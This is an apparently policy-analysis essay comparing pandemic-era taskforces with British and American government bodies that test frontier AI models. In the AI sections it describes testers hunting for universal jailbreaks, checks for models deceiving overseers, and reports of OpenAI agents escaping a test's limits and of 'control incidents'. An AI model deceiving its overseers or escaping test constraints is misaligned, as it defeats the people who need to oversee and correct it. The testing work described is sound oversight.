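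But finding infected people reduces transmission only if they and their contacts stay at home. SAGE concluded in September 2020 that the system was having a marginal effect on transmission. In one large series of surveys, fewer than half of the people with symptoms said they had isolated fully, and many could not afford to lose their wages. The government did not offer a £500 payment to people on low incomes until late September, and many of them did not qualify. Harding has said she repeatedly asked the Treasury for more generous support. Hits Radio reports that the inquiry also found the financial and practical help insufficient.

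Local public health teams knew their areas, but the national system was slow to share data with them and at first gave most tracing to call centres. In *ADPH responds to Covid-19 Public Inquiry Report on Module 7*, the Association of Directors of Public Health says that local teams need data down to postcode level (De Souza, 2026). The association supports the inquiry's proposal for a single national system, provided local government helps design it.

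GCN Chambers' *Module 7 hears asymptomatic spread of Covid not taken seriously enough* (2025) gives the total budget of the test, trace and isolate programmes as £37 billion. This was a budget for two years, though it is often quoted as the cost. Test and Trace spent about £13.5 billion in its first year. In October 2021 the Public Accounts Committee called the sums "eye-watering" and concluded that Test and Trace had not achieved its main aim of breaking chains of transmission. Without it, however, hospitals and care homes would have had far fewer tests, and nobody has a good estimate of how many more people would have died.

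### Preparations that existed on paper

In October 2016 about 950 people from government, the health service and local emergency bodies rehearsed Britain's response to an influenza pandemic in a three-day simulation called Exercise Cygnus. The report on the exercise found British preparations "not sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic". It made 22 recommendations, of which the government had completed only eight by June 2020. Officials had moved to planning for a possible no-deal exit from the European Union. The government did not publish the report until October 2020, after a newspaper had obtained a copy.

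The government's defenders point out that Cygnus concerned influenza, and that it led to useful work, including draft emergency laws that ministers adapted in March 2020. They add that planning for a no-deal Brexit improved the supply of medicines. But the government had also run a smaller exercise on MERS in 2016, which had raised the need for quarantine and contact tracing. In its first report, in July 2024, the inquiry concluded that Britain had prepared for the wrong pandemic. Britain's plans assumed the virus would spread whatever anyone did, so officials gave little thought to stopping it.

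In the United States, the argument has centred on a White House office for global health security and biodefence, which the Obama administration created after the Ebola epidemic of 2014–16. In May 2018 John Bolton, Trump's national security adviser, closed it as a separate unit. Its head left, and most of the remaining staff joined a directorate that also dealt with weapons of mass destruction. Beth Cameron, who had run the office under Obama, argued in March 2020 that its closure had left nobody in the White House whose main job was to notice a pandemic early. Tim Morrison, who had led the merged directorate, replied that the experts had kept working on biodefence and that combining overlapping teams had made them more effective.

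The merger did not remove all the government's expertise, and nobody can show that the old office would have prevented the testing failure, which happened at the CDC. The office might have warned President Trump earlier, but he received several warnings in January and February anyway. Congress created a new pandemic office by law in 2022. The second Trump administration left it almost without staff, so even a law could not guarantee that the White House would keep this capacity.

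### Appointments without competition

Bingham's appointment drew criticism because she ran a biotechnology investment firm, had been at university with Johnson and was married to a Treasury minister. She acknowledges that Johnson largely made the choice and that there was no open selection. Officials examined her interests before confirming her. She left two outside bodies and agreed that her firm's funds would not invest in COVID-19 vaccine companies while she was in post. A public fund that the firm managed also stopped trading any vaccine shares until a year after she left, although this could have cost its investors money.

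The American arrangements were looser. Slaoui left Moderna's board and sold his shares in the company, but he kept about $10 million of GSK stock while GSK was developing a vaccine with Warp Speed's support. He was paid one dollar and served as a contractor, so he did not have to publish his finances as a senior official would. He promised to donate any gain in the value of the shares to medical research, but this did not address the lack of public scrutiny.

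Informal appointments are usually defended on the grounds that an open competition takes months and that nearly all of the few people who understand vaccine development have ties to the industry. This is convincing for a six-month post at the height of an emergency. It is less convincing as a defence of the method in general, because Harding was also chosen informally and her background fitted her job much less well. In 2022 the High Court ruled that the health secretary had broken equality law in the way he chose her to chair a new public health body in August 2020, when the first emergency had passed. But it rejected the claim that he always had to hold an open competition. A government could reasonably appoint someone immediately, publish their interests and hold a competition within a few months.

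### What became of the vaccine teams

Operation Warp Speed lost its name in early 2021, and the defence department withdrew at the end of that year. A permanent office in the health department took over the work and some of the staff. In August 2025 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., began winding down 22 BARDA mRNA vaccine projects worth almost $500 million. He argued that such vaccines do not protect well against upper-airway infections. However, they had proved very effective against severe illness in 2021, and no other technology had produced a vaccine faster.

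In Britain, Dix took over from Bingham in December 2020 but, by Bingham's account, never received a formal letter of appointment or the same authority, and resigned. The taskforce moved to the health department, and officials ended its relationships with most of the industry experts. UKHSA's *Module 4 Closing Statement on Behalf of the UK Health Security Agency* (2025) lists the taskforce and NHS Test and Trace among the bodies whose expertise the agency now brings together. Bingham thinks little of the taskforce's expertise survived and that Whitehall has gone back to "business as usual".

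Bingham and Dix are judging their own successors, but the loss of planned manufacturing capacity is easier to check. Britain had been building a Vaccine Manufacturing and Innovation Centre to make new vaccines in an emergency. The government sold the unfinished site to an American company, Catalent, which announced in November 2022 that it was pausing the project. Covid-19 Bereaved Families for Justice UK's *Closing Submissions For Module 4* (2025) cites Dix's evidence about this failure and an unsuccessful attempt to have GSK make vaccines in Britain. However, the government also signed a ten-year partnership with Moderna, which opened a vaccine factory in Oxfordshire in 2025. The factory gives Britain its own supply of mRNA vaccines, but not of the other types that Bingham's team had bought.

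A parliamentary committee proposed a national vaccine agency to preserve the taskforce's work, according to The BMJ. In her April 2026 report, Hallett preferred a smaller permanent body, a panel of pharmaceutical experts to oversee preparations, and plans to set up specialist taskforces quickly in the next pandemic. Her July report on procurement recommended a pool of officials trained in emergency buying, a reserve like NEST. This combination fits the evidence well, since the temporary teams did best where permanent institutions had already done the preparatory work.

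### The five questions

Companies gave the vaccine teams confidential data because they wanted contracts, and large trials then showed clearly which vaccines worked. The people managing tests and lockdowns had no comparable source of information. They had to find out where the virus was from a testing system that was failing, because no company or other organisation had records of its spread to give them.

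The difference in expertise was partly a matter of choice. Bingham replaced general consultants with people who had developed vaccines, whereas Test and Trace gave much of its work to consultants and call-centre companies even though local councils already employed experienced contact tracers. The CDC and SAGE had excellent scientists but needed more people who knew how to manufacture test kits or run testing on a national scale.

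The vaccine teams got most of the authority they needed from their budgets, because companies readily accepted contracts. Ministers still made the final decisions, and made them quickly. Harding could also spend heavily, but she could not decide how much to pay people for staying at home, and a legal duty to isolate came into force only in late September 2020. In the United States, governors controlled most closures, so the White House task force depended on persuasion and on a president who often undermined it.

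Companies owned most of the tools for making vaccines, although the American government could use the Army and the Defense Production Act to help them. Britain had no comparable industrial base and bought much of its supply abroad. Both countries lacked testing laboratories that could switch to a new disease at once. Britain built very large laboratories during 2020 and 2021 and then closed most of them, including one in Leamington Spa that opened in the summer of 2021 and shut within two years.

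## Britain's Frontier AI Taskforce and the institute it became

Britain modelled its first government team for frontier AI on the Vaccine Taskforce. Rishi Sunak's government announced the team in April 2023, five months after the release of ChatGPT, and gave it £100 million. Its successor, the AI Security Institute, has more than 100 technical staff and tests many of the most capable models before release. But it has no legal powers, so it can test an unreleased model only if the developer agrees.

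### A start-up inside government

The team was originally called the Foundation Model Taskforce, after the large general-purpose models on which companies build other products. In *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, the UK government promised it "the same agility and delegated authority" as the vaccine team. Hogarth, who led the taskforce, reported directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary. He had founded a concert-listings company and a venture capital fund, and had co-written an annual review of AI since 2018. In April 2023 he had argued in the Financial Times for slowing the race to build "God-like AI". He had also invested in AI companies, including Anthropic, and agreed to measures to manage the conflict of interest.

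Hogarth had less to bargain with than Kate Bingham had in 2020, because AI companies did not need the taskforce's money. He could offer them free testing, access to government experts on weapons and hacking, and the goodwill of a prime minister who had made AI safety a personal priority. In June 2023 Sunak announced that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would give the government early access to their models. He also called an international summit at Bletchley Park for that November, which gave the new team a deadline.

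In its first progress report, the team, now called the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023), described itself as "a start-up inside government". It argued that a neutral body had to test models because companies would otherwise be "marking their own homework". Computer Weekly reported that within 11 weeks Hogarth had recruited researchers from DeepMind, Microsoft and several research organisations, with more than 50 years of combined experience in frontier AI. He called this a tenfold increase, which implies that the government started with about five years' experience, perhaps held by one or two people. Seven weeks later, in the second report (*Frontier AI Taskforce*), Hogarth put the figure at 150 years and listed 11 partner organisations with knowledge of biosecurity, cybersecurity and deceptive behaviour by AI.

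The taskforce hired so quickly partly because it borrowed academics and paid outside organisations for specialist work. It also offered far more than normal civil service pay. The AI Security Institute has advertised technical jobs at between about £65,000 and £145,000 a year, combining an ordinary civil service salary with a large technical allowance. It adds a pension contribution worth 28.97% of base salary. Leading AI companies still pay experienced researchers several times as much. Applicants to the institute take coding tests and technical interviews.

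Despite all this, the team still had to deal with Whitehall bureaucracy. In the fourth progress report, published by the AI Security Institute in May 2024, Hogarth mentioned "the difficulties and bureaucracy we've overcome" but did not describe them.

### From taskforce to institute

Sunak turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute at the Bletchley summit in November 2023. According to the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, its job was to build up evidence about advanced AI so that progress would not catch Britain and other countries "off guard". It would advise the people who make rules but would not make or enforce them itself.

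In February 2025 the Labour government changed the AI Safety Institute's name to the AI Security Institute. Kyle (2025), then technology secretary, told a parliamentary committee that the new name better reflected its focus on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. Critics saw the change as a concession to an American administration that disliked talk of AI safety. Even so, the institute kept studying whether people could lose control of AI systems.

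The institute has now served three prime ministers, while the Vaccine Taskforce lost most of its outside experts within about a year of Bingham's departure. One likely reason is that the vaccine team finished its main task, whereas AI companies release new models every few months. The government also set the institute's budget several years ahead, and Hogarth stayed on as chair.

### Staff, money and computers

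The AI Security Institute lists more than 100 technical staff. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, came from OpenAI and also advises the prime minister on AI. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, previously worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Henry de Zoete, who advised Sunak on AI, is now its director.

The government does not appear to publish the institute's staff turnover rate, but at least three people have been its director or interim director since 2023. Peter Wallich, a former senior adviser there, described pay, promotion and security clearance as obstacles to keeping experts in government (GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government*).

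The research budget of DSIT, then the institute's parent department, allocates the institute £66 million for 2025/26 and £60 million a year from 2026/27 to 2029/30. Inflation will reduce what this buys. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) cites Bloomberg's description of the institute as the best-funded government-backed AI body in the world, ahead of its American counterpart. The November 2026 Budget added £500 million, but only part of this is for testing frontier AI. Its other purposes include cyber defences for schools, hospitals and councils.

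For large experiments the institute can use Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer in Bristol with 5,448 advanced Nvidia chips. Those are enough for serious safety research but far too few to train a model like those of the leading companies, which use hundreds of thousands. When the institute tests an unreleased model, the model normally runs on the developer's computers.

### How the institute tests a model

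A developer usually gives the institute remote access to a nearly finished model shortly before release. Sometimes the developer also supplies a version without the usual safeguards. Researchers need this version because a model whose safeguards block questions about a dangerous virus may still be able to explain how to make one, and a criminal might get around the safeguards.

The researchers ask the model difficult questions about biology and chemistry and compare its answers with those of human experts. They also give it hacking tasks on simulated computer networks and check whether it tries to deceive its overseers. Another team attacks the safeguards, looking above all for a "universal jailbreak", a single method that gets a model to answer almost any forbidden question.

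The institute's first published results, from May 2024, covered five models that were already public, and basic jailbreaks worked on all of them. At first, companies were slow to hand over unreleased models despite their promises to Sunak, and the institute did not publish a full pre-release test of a leading American model until November 2024. Access then improved. A minister told the House of Lords in June 2026 that the institute was one of only a few organisations to test Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before release (Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)).

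The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, drew on two years of tests of more than 30 systems. Digital Watch's *UK report quantifies rapid advances in frontier AI capabilities* reports its finding that models completed under 9% of apprentice-level hacking tasks in 2023 and about 50% in 2025. These figures are better evidence of fast-growing ability than of likely damage, because the models were given set tasks, while defenders of a real network may notice an attack.

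Safeguards improved too. The time the institute's testers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours between two generations of models, roughly a 40-fold increase, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. The testers still got past the safeguards of every system they tested.

Some of the improvement came directly from the institute's work. In September 2025 Anthropic wrote that British and American government testers had found a universal jailbreak, and that it had redesigned part of its safeguards in response instead of just blocking that attack. OpenAI wrote that the institute had sent it more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its protections against biological misuse, and that it had changed its systems in response. Both companies had given the testers unprotected models and details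 of how their safeguards worked. These accounts come from the companies, which had reasons to present the cooperation favourably, but the changes they describe are specific.

The AI Security Institute also studies whether people will be able to oversee future models. Its researchers interviewed 25 experts for *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, a report published in May 2026. Overseers need to check a model for worrying tendencies before release, monitor it while people use it, and investigate when something goes wrong. The report examines how well current methods do these jobs and how they could fail as models become more capable and work for longer without supervision.

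### When the White House intervened

In September 2026 the institute temporarily lost access to some of the most important new models. The White House's Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share them with the institute until the American government had tested them. An official told Politico that this was "because they're American companies". Stan reports that Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model. Kelly (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that the two companies released Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September, and that the institute was not expected to receive these either.

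The White House dropped the request within weeks. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) reported the change on 12 October, citing the Telegraph. American developers were again free to share unreleased models with the institute, but were not required to.

This episode only partly supports the case for legislation, though it is often used to argue for it. Parliament could make testing a condition of offering a model in Britain. In September, however, such a law would have left the companies with conflicting instructions from two governments, and they might have launched later in Britain than elsewhere. The law would at least have given ministers something to negotiate with, whereas without it they had to rely on persuading Washington.

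### Voluntary access or legal powers

The main argument for keeping access voluntary is that companies may tell a helpful partner more than they would tell an inspector. OpenAI and Anthropic shared unprotected models and internal details of their safeguards, which the drafters of a law might not have thought to demand. A company facing a fine would have its lawyers check every document before sharing it. Most frontier developers are also based in the United States or China, where British officials cannot search offices or seize computers.

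Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, has also argued that the state needs expertise before new rules can work. In a speech on 12 October, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) recalled that early laws protecting child workers achieved little until Parliament created a factory inspectorate of just four men in 1833. He promised to "legislate wherever necessary" but not to rely on law alone. The example also supports his critics, because Parliament gave the inspectors powers to enter mills and enforce the rules, and the AI Security Institute has neither power.

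Another weakness of voluntary testing is that a developer with an especially dangerous model may have the most reason to refuse. The institute also depends on the goodwill of the companies it assesses, which could make it reluctant to embarrass them. There is no public evidence that it has softened a finding, but outsiders would struggle to tell. Like the institute, INPO had no legal powers over the American nuclear plants it assessed, but the NRC could close a plant, whereas no British regulator has an equivalent power over AI developers.

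The Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026, makes the fullest case for new powers. The committee calls the institute's work "invaluable" but points out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to a model, disclosure of an incident, or action when the institute and a company disagree about a danger. It identifies ten gaps in British arrangements, which lack, among other things, legal powers to obtain models, compulsory incident reporting, independent checks on companies' safety claims, rules for models that companies use internally before release, and a power to restrict or halt deployment.

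The committee thought one law would not be enough, and also suggested a general duty on developers to prevent harm and an international convention. Models with openly published weights, the numbers that make a model work, are particularly hard to regulate. Once a developer publishes the weights, anyone can copy the model, so an order to withdraw it achieves very little.

### British plans for an AI law

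Labour promised in its 2024 election manifesto to put binding rules on the few companies developing the most powerful models. Later that year Kyle said a bill would make the companies' voluntary testing agreements legally binding. The government repeatedly delayed the bill, and Britain still has no law specifically for frontier AI.

Ministers have preferred to regulate AI "at the point of use", so a medical regulator deals with AI in medicine and a financial regulator with AI in banking. In an April 2026 answer to an MP who asked about compulsory safety assessments, Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, gave the institute the task of providing evidence for government decisions. Regulation at the point of use suits a faulty diagnostic tool, which has an identifiable user and regulator, but it does much less about a model that causes problems inside its developer's laboratory.

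On 14 September 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) called for a dedicated AI bill, a new regulator and a ban on the most dangerous uses. The committee's chair, Alex Sobel, wanted a regulator "with the teeth to ensure enforcement" (Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026)). The committee's main examples were sexual deepfakes, the profiling of prisoners, automated discipline at work and facial recognition. A bill focused on these harms could protect many people without giving the institute the right to test unreleased models.

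Narayan responded to the growing pressure by saying he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill" (Breese, 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*). He also suggested that Britain had effectively banned superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, because copyright law prevented companies from training frontier models there. John Buyers, a technology lawyer, told Breese that this overstated the law. A company that trains on unlicensed material risks being sued by the owners, but no law forbids it to build the model. Copyright law also doesn't stop models trained abroad from being used in Britain.

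Andy Burnham, who became prime minister in July, announced a Cabinet committee on AI on 30 November and will chair it. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out the "Manchester Compact", the agreement he wants from other countries during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. Under it, people should be able to notice when an AI system goes wrong and intervene, developers should report risks and incidents quickly, independent experts should check developers' work, and AI should serve the public. Burnham told MPs that the experts could work inside the companies' laboratories (Byrne, 2026, *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*), much as the NRC's resident inspectors work inside nuclear plants.

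Burnham indicated that these principles should come before a British AI bill, as Business Quarter reported in December. His case is reasonable, since a British law alone is not enough to address a danger created in California or Hangzhou. But the G20 has no means of enforcing an agreement, and its members may take years to reach one. Without waiting for the rest of the world, Britain could require developers that sell there to report serious incidents.

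The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, already before Parliament, would require essential services, data centres and some IT companies to report serious attacks within 24 hours. It would help the government learn about an AI-enabled attack on a hospital, but probably not about a model that had escaped from a developer's test environment and done no damage in Britain.

### The five questions

The institute gets good information about the models it tests but much less about what happens inside the companies that build them. After several OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test in July 2026, the chair of the Commons science committee wrote to Narayan in September to ask for an update (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). In its November letter to Burnham, the AI Security Institute (2026) warned that companies were using AI to build their next models, but said it was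 "highly uncertain" how far this would go. The companies hold most of the data that could reduce that uncertainty.

The institute's greatest strength is its expertise. Its staff already understand the technology, unlike Chu's advisers during the Gulf oil spill, and many have built frontier models. Its authority comes almost entirely from its reputation and its access to the prime minister. It can warn a company that a model is dangerous and advise ministers to act, but neither the institute nor ministers have a specific legal power to delay the model's release.

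The institute's own tools include private test questions, simulated networks and Inspect, a program for running evaluations that other researchers can use for free. It can test openly published models at any time, but it needs permission to examine the newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google before release.

Nearly everything the taskforce built has survived, including its methods, many of its relationships with companies and its unusual pay scales. But the institute is part of a government department, and ministers could reorganise or close it without passing a law. In July 2026 Burnham's government abolished DSIT and moved its work into a larger business department. Lionel Tarassenko, an engineer who sits in the House of Lords, warned that the reorganisation would take 12 months, or "three generations of frontier AI models" (Computer Weekly).

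Parliament's supervision of the institute is also weak. In September 2026 the Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained to de Zoete that the institute had taken almost two months to answer a request for a meeting, then offered a date when MPs were away.

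## The US government's AI testing centre

The United States announced its AI testing centre in November 2023, at the same summit where Britain announced its institute. The centre is part of the Commerce Department and is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It has continued under a new president and been renamed twice, but Congress has never passed a law establishing it or giving it powers. Since June 2026, the National Security Agency (NSA), the intelligence agency that breaks foreign codes and protects the government's communications, has been responsible for some of the most sensitive testing.

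### Three names in three years

President Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023, and days later his administration announced the US AI Safety Institute, housed in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST is a research agency that develops measurement methods and technical standards but does not regulate companies. A 2020 law already required it to study AI risks and support voluntary standards, which gave the institute a legal basis for testing models but no power to make developers provide them. Biden's order also directed the Commerce Department to use the Defense Production Act to make developers of the largest models report their safety tests.

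The institute's initial budget was $10 million, according to EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute*. Its first director was Elizabeth Kelly, who had been an economic adviser in Biden's White House, and its chief technology officer was Elham Tabassi, a NIST scientist. More than 280 organisations joined its advisory consortium. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements to let the institute test their models.

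Trump revoked Biden's order within hours of returning to office in January 2025, which ended the reporting requirement. The institute survived, but Kelly left in February and the administration did not include the institute in an AI summit in Paris. In June Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) reported that it would focus more on the potential of commercial AI while still testing for safety problems. According to ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, Lutnick had said a week earlier that companies wanted somewhere to have a model checked, but that "we're not going to regulate it".

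The centre's work changed less than its name. Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) described an early draft of the announcement that kept largely the same responsibilities. The centre got its third name after the president ordered the executive branch to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy*.

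NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* sets out the centre's current mission, which is to be the industry's main contact in government and to sign voluntary testing agreements. The centre leads unclassified evaluations of "demonstrable risks" such as hacking and biological and chemical weapons, and checks foreign models for hidden backdoors. It is also supposed to protect American companies from "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by other governments. CAISSI's staff have to promote an industry whose products they test. This conflict of interest is milder than the Minerals Management Service's was before the Gulf oil spill, because CAISSI collects no money from AI companies.

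### Money and leadership

CAISSI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report. This is no more than the institute started with in 2024, although there are now many more models and they are far more capable. NEST, the nuclear emergency reserve, has a budget 26 times as large. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

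In April 2026 the government hired a director for the centre and dismissed him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science. Fall resigned in July after about three months, less than two weeks before the deadline for a new federal testing framework. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports a Commerce Department official's explanation that the appointment had been interim from the outset. Officials expected to name a new director within weeks, but in November Arvind Raman, the head of NIST, was still running the centre as well. If the official was right, Fall did not necessarily leave because of a quarrel, but the department had left the centre without a permanent leader during the most important change in federal AI testing since 2023.

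### What the centre still publishes

The centre still publishes some of its work, although the Associated Press reported that it had stopped publishing its research. The Associated Press also reported that in August Congress began asking why reports on the safety of certain AI systems had stopped. The publications that NIST lists include an assessment of GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Z.ai released on 14 August, and guidance on AI incidents from October. A draft on measuring "uplift", the extra ability that an AI system gives its users, is open for comment until February 2027.

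Reports on American companies' newest models seem to be missing. In 2024 the institute and its British counterpart published a joint test of a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The centre's assessments of particular models in 2026 have mostly covered Chinese ones, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and two versions of GLM. The developers of these models publish the weights, so the centre can test them without permission.

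In its July report on GLM-5.2, NIST (2026) found that the model may be harder to jailbreak than other Chinese open models, but warned that people who run it on their own computers can get around the safeguards. NIST also compares models on a scale where a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task. If one model has a 50% chance of solving a task, a model scoring 400 points higher has a chance of about 91%.

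The closest the centre has come to incident reporting is the October guidance, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026). It defines a control incident as an AI agent taking significant actions that nobody told it to take and that break its operator's rules or security measures. It also defines near-misses, like the one the nuclear industry had at Davis-Besse. The ten practices include limiting agents' access to networks, rehearsing emergencies, keeping evidence and notifying the government. All ten are voluntary, so a company can follow the technical advice without disclosing an incident.

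### Closer to the White House

On 12 October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing the news site The Information, said that three senior CAISSI officials would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Six months earlier, Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the centre. A White House official blamed the change on coordination problems with the Commerce Department. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that the reporting arrangement with the White House was informal.

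Critics fear that the White House could alter or bury findings that embarrass the technology industry. A tester who answers to the president's advisers may find it harder to warn the public about a model those advisers want American companies to release quickly. NIST's scientists do not regulate anyone, but their results are valuable in large part because of their reputation for neutral measurement.

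Other observers think the move could give the centre more influence and perhaps more money. This is plausible, because the centre had little of either under the Commerce Department, and the White House was already making the important decisions, including September's request to withhold new models from the British institute. A president's backing also helped Harold Denton at Three Mile Island, but he could speak freely and draw on the NRC's legal powers.

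The timing is inconclusive. Congress was asking about the missing reports two months before news of the move, so the move cannot explain their absence, but Kratsios and Cairncross had apparently been helping to run the centre since about April. A larger budget or a new public report criticising an American model would support the hopeful reading, but neither had appeared by early November.

### The order of 2 June 2026

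Trump at first opposed new checks on AI. His administration changed course after April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model very good at finding weaknesses in software. According to O'Brien (2026), in *Trump killed his own AI order*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the head of the Federal Reserve soon called in Wall Street's chief executives to warn them. Trump cancelled the signing of a first order on 21 May because he thought it might slow American companies, then signed another on 2 June without a ceremony.

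The order, White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave the NSA, the Treasury and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks, 60 days to set up a testing process. It works in this order:

1. The agencies develop a classified benchmark, a secret set of tests that measures how good a model is at hacking and related tasks.
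2. The NSA's director, after consulting other officials, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
3. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building is covered.
4. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other trusted partners.
5. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that organisations such as power companies can strengthen their defences early.

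Under the order, the 30 days come before a model goes to trusted partners, which may be well before the public gets it. News reports often described the period instead as a review before public release. Every step is voluntary for the developer, and the order rules out using this process to create a compulsory licence for new models.

Trump also gave the Treasury 30 days to form a clearinghouse for software weaknesses, which companies could join voluntarily. The clearinghouse should stop AI systems from duplicating each other's scans, confirm which flaws are real and decide which repairs are most urgent. CISA had to issue binding instructions for civilian agencies' networks and help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive AI tools.

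CISA was badly placed to take on more work. Frazier and Rozenshtein estimate in *Dominating AI Requires Understanding AI* (2026) that budget cuts had removed about 1,000 of its employees, roughly a third, and that it planned to hire just over 300. The order depended on money that Congress had already provided.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google welcomed the order. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, also supported it but complained that the administration was rebuilding "something it hastily dismantled in its first year". Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute approved of the voluntary approach but thought the NSA's director had too much discretion. He feared that the government could use that discretion against a company such as Anthropic, which was in a legal dispute with the Pentagon. Secret tests stop developers from training a model to pass them, but they also make this kind of abuse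 hard for outsiders to detect.

### Two kinds of review

The order gives the Commerce Department only a small role, requiring the other agencies to consult it through the director of NIST. It does not name CAISI, whose agreements with companies continue separately. A developer may face two reviews of the same model, an unclassified one by CAISI that can cover biology and chemistry as well as hacking, and a classified one that concentrates on hacking. A model that was poor at hacking but could help someone make a dangerous virus might not count as "covered", so the centre's broader testing is still needed.

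There appears to be no public list of the models the government has reviewed. They certainly include some of OpenAI's and Anthropic's, because both companies signed agreements in 2024 and the White House wanted to test their new models before Britain did in September 2026. Google planned to send executives to the cancelled signing in May, but this does not show which of its models, if any, the government reviewed.

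The reviews may also be less voluntary than the order suggests. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more closely than the public knows, and that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models". The article compares this to a secret regulatory regime. It does not identify the models or explain how the government stopped them, so it is unclear whether companies obeyed orders, took advice or gave way to pressure. A company with government contracts might well feel obliged to comply with a request from the White House.

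### The NSA and cryptography

In December 2026 the NSA showed how useful a permanent body of specialists can be. While testing unreleased models, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. VandeHei reports that at least three companies, including Google to a lesser extent, told the NSA and CAISSI that they were making much faster progress than expected. The companies had not broken widely used encryption but thought they might be able to with enough computing power.

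On 3 December the New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause this research. According to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026), the agency also wanted the companies to limit any later work to a small team that would coordinate with it. Intelligence officials reportedly feared that China might steal the results. The NSA disputed the reports five days later, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026).

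Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) did not announce a pause in their joint statement of 5 December. They said they had reported the weaknesses promptly, restricted access to the findings and consulted the government closely about what to disclose. They planned to move their own systems to newer cryptography by mid-2027, several years earlier than previously planned. They also argued that stopping legitimate research would not prevent adversaries from making the same discoveries. This is a reasonable objection to a long pause, but a short one could have given banks and hospitals more time to prepare.

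The NSA was ready for this problem because it employs many mathematicians with security clearances who spend their careers making and breaking codes. NIST had also prepared a replacement. In 2016 it began a public competition for "post-quantum" cryptography, which should resist attack even by future quantum computers, and it published the first standards in 2024. These standards use different mathematics, so the new weaknesses do not affect them, and they were already available when the NSA urged organisations to switch immediately.

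VandeHei calls the NSA the only federal agency able to test the best models thoroughly. This is probably true of some classified hacking tests, but CAISI's staff helped find a universal jailbreak in Anthropic's safeguards in 2025, and the nuclear weapons laboratories also have relevant knowledge. The NSA's skill in breaking codes is of limited use in judging whether a model will deceive its overseers or help a terrorist grow a virus. Its missions of protecting American systems and spying on foreign ones can also conflict, since a weakness that endangers American banks may help the agency read foreign messages.

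### The five questions

The government gets much of its information about unreleased models from the companies that build them. It learned of the cryptographic weaknesses because Anthropic and OpenAI reported them, and it may not know which models the companies use only internally. Frazier and Rozenshtein suggest that the president use the Defense Production Act to survey the companies about these models every quarter. Existing law may therefore allow the government to collect more information than it currently does.

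Federal expertise is deep in cryptography and thinner elsewhere. In *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda*, the Federation of American Scientists argues that no federal institution combines the flexibility, scale and technical depth the work requires. It proposes a national AI laboratory that the government would sponsor under the same arrangement as Los Alamos and Sandia. CAISSI's predecessor would provide a base of expertise. CAISSI has experienced testers, but its $10 million in funding has to cover them and everything else it does.

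Neither CAISSI nor the other agencies have legal authority over a model's release under the June order. If VandeHei is right, the White House has considerable informal power, which it can use quickly, but this leaves companies with no published standard to meet and no clear way to appeal. The best tools for testing a model's hacking ability are probably in the NSA's classified facilities, where other researchers cannot use them or check the results.

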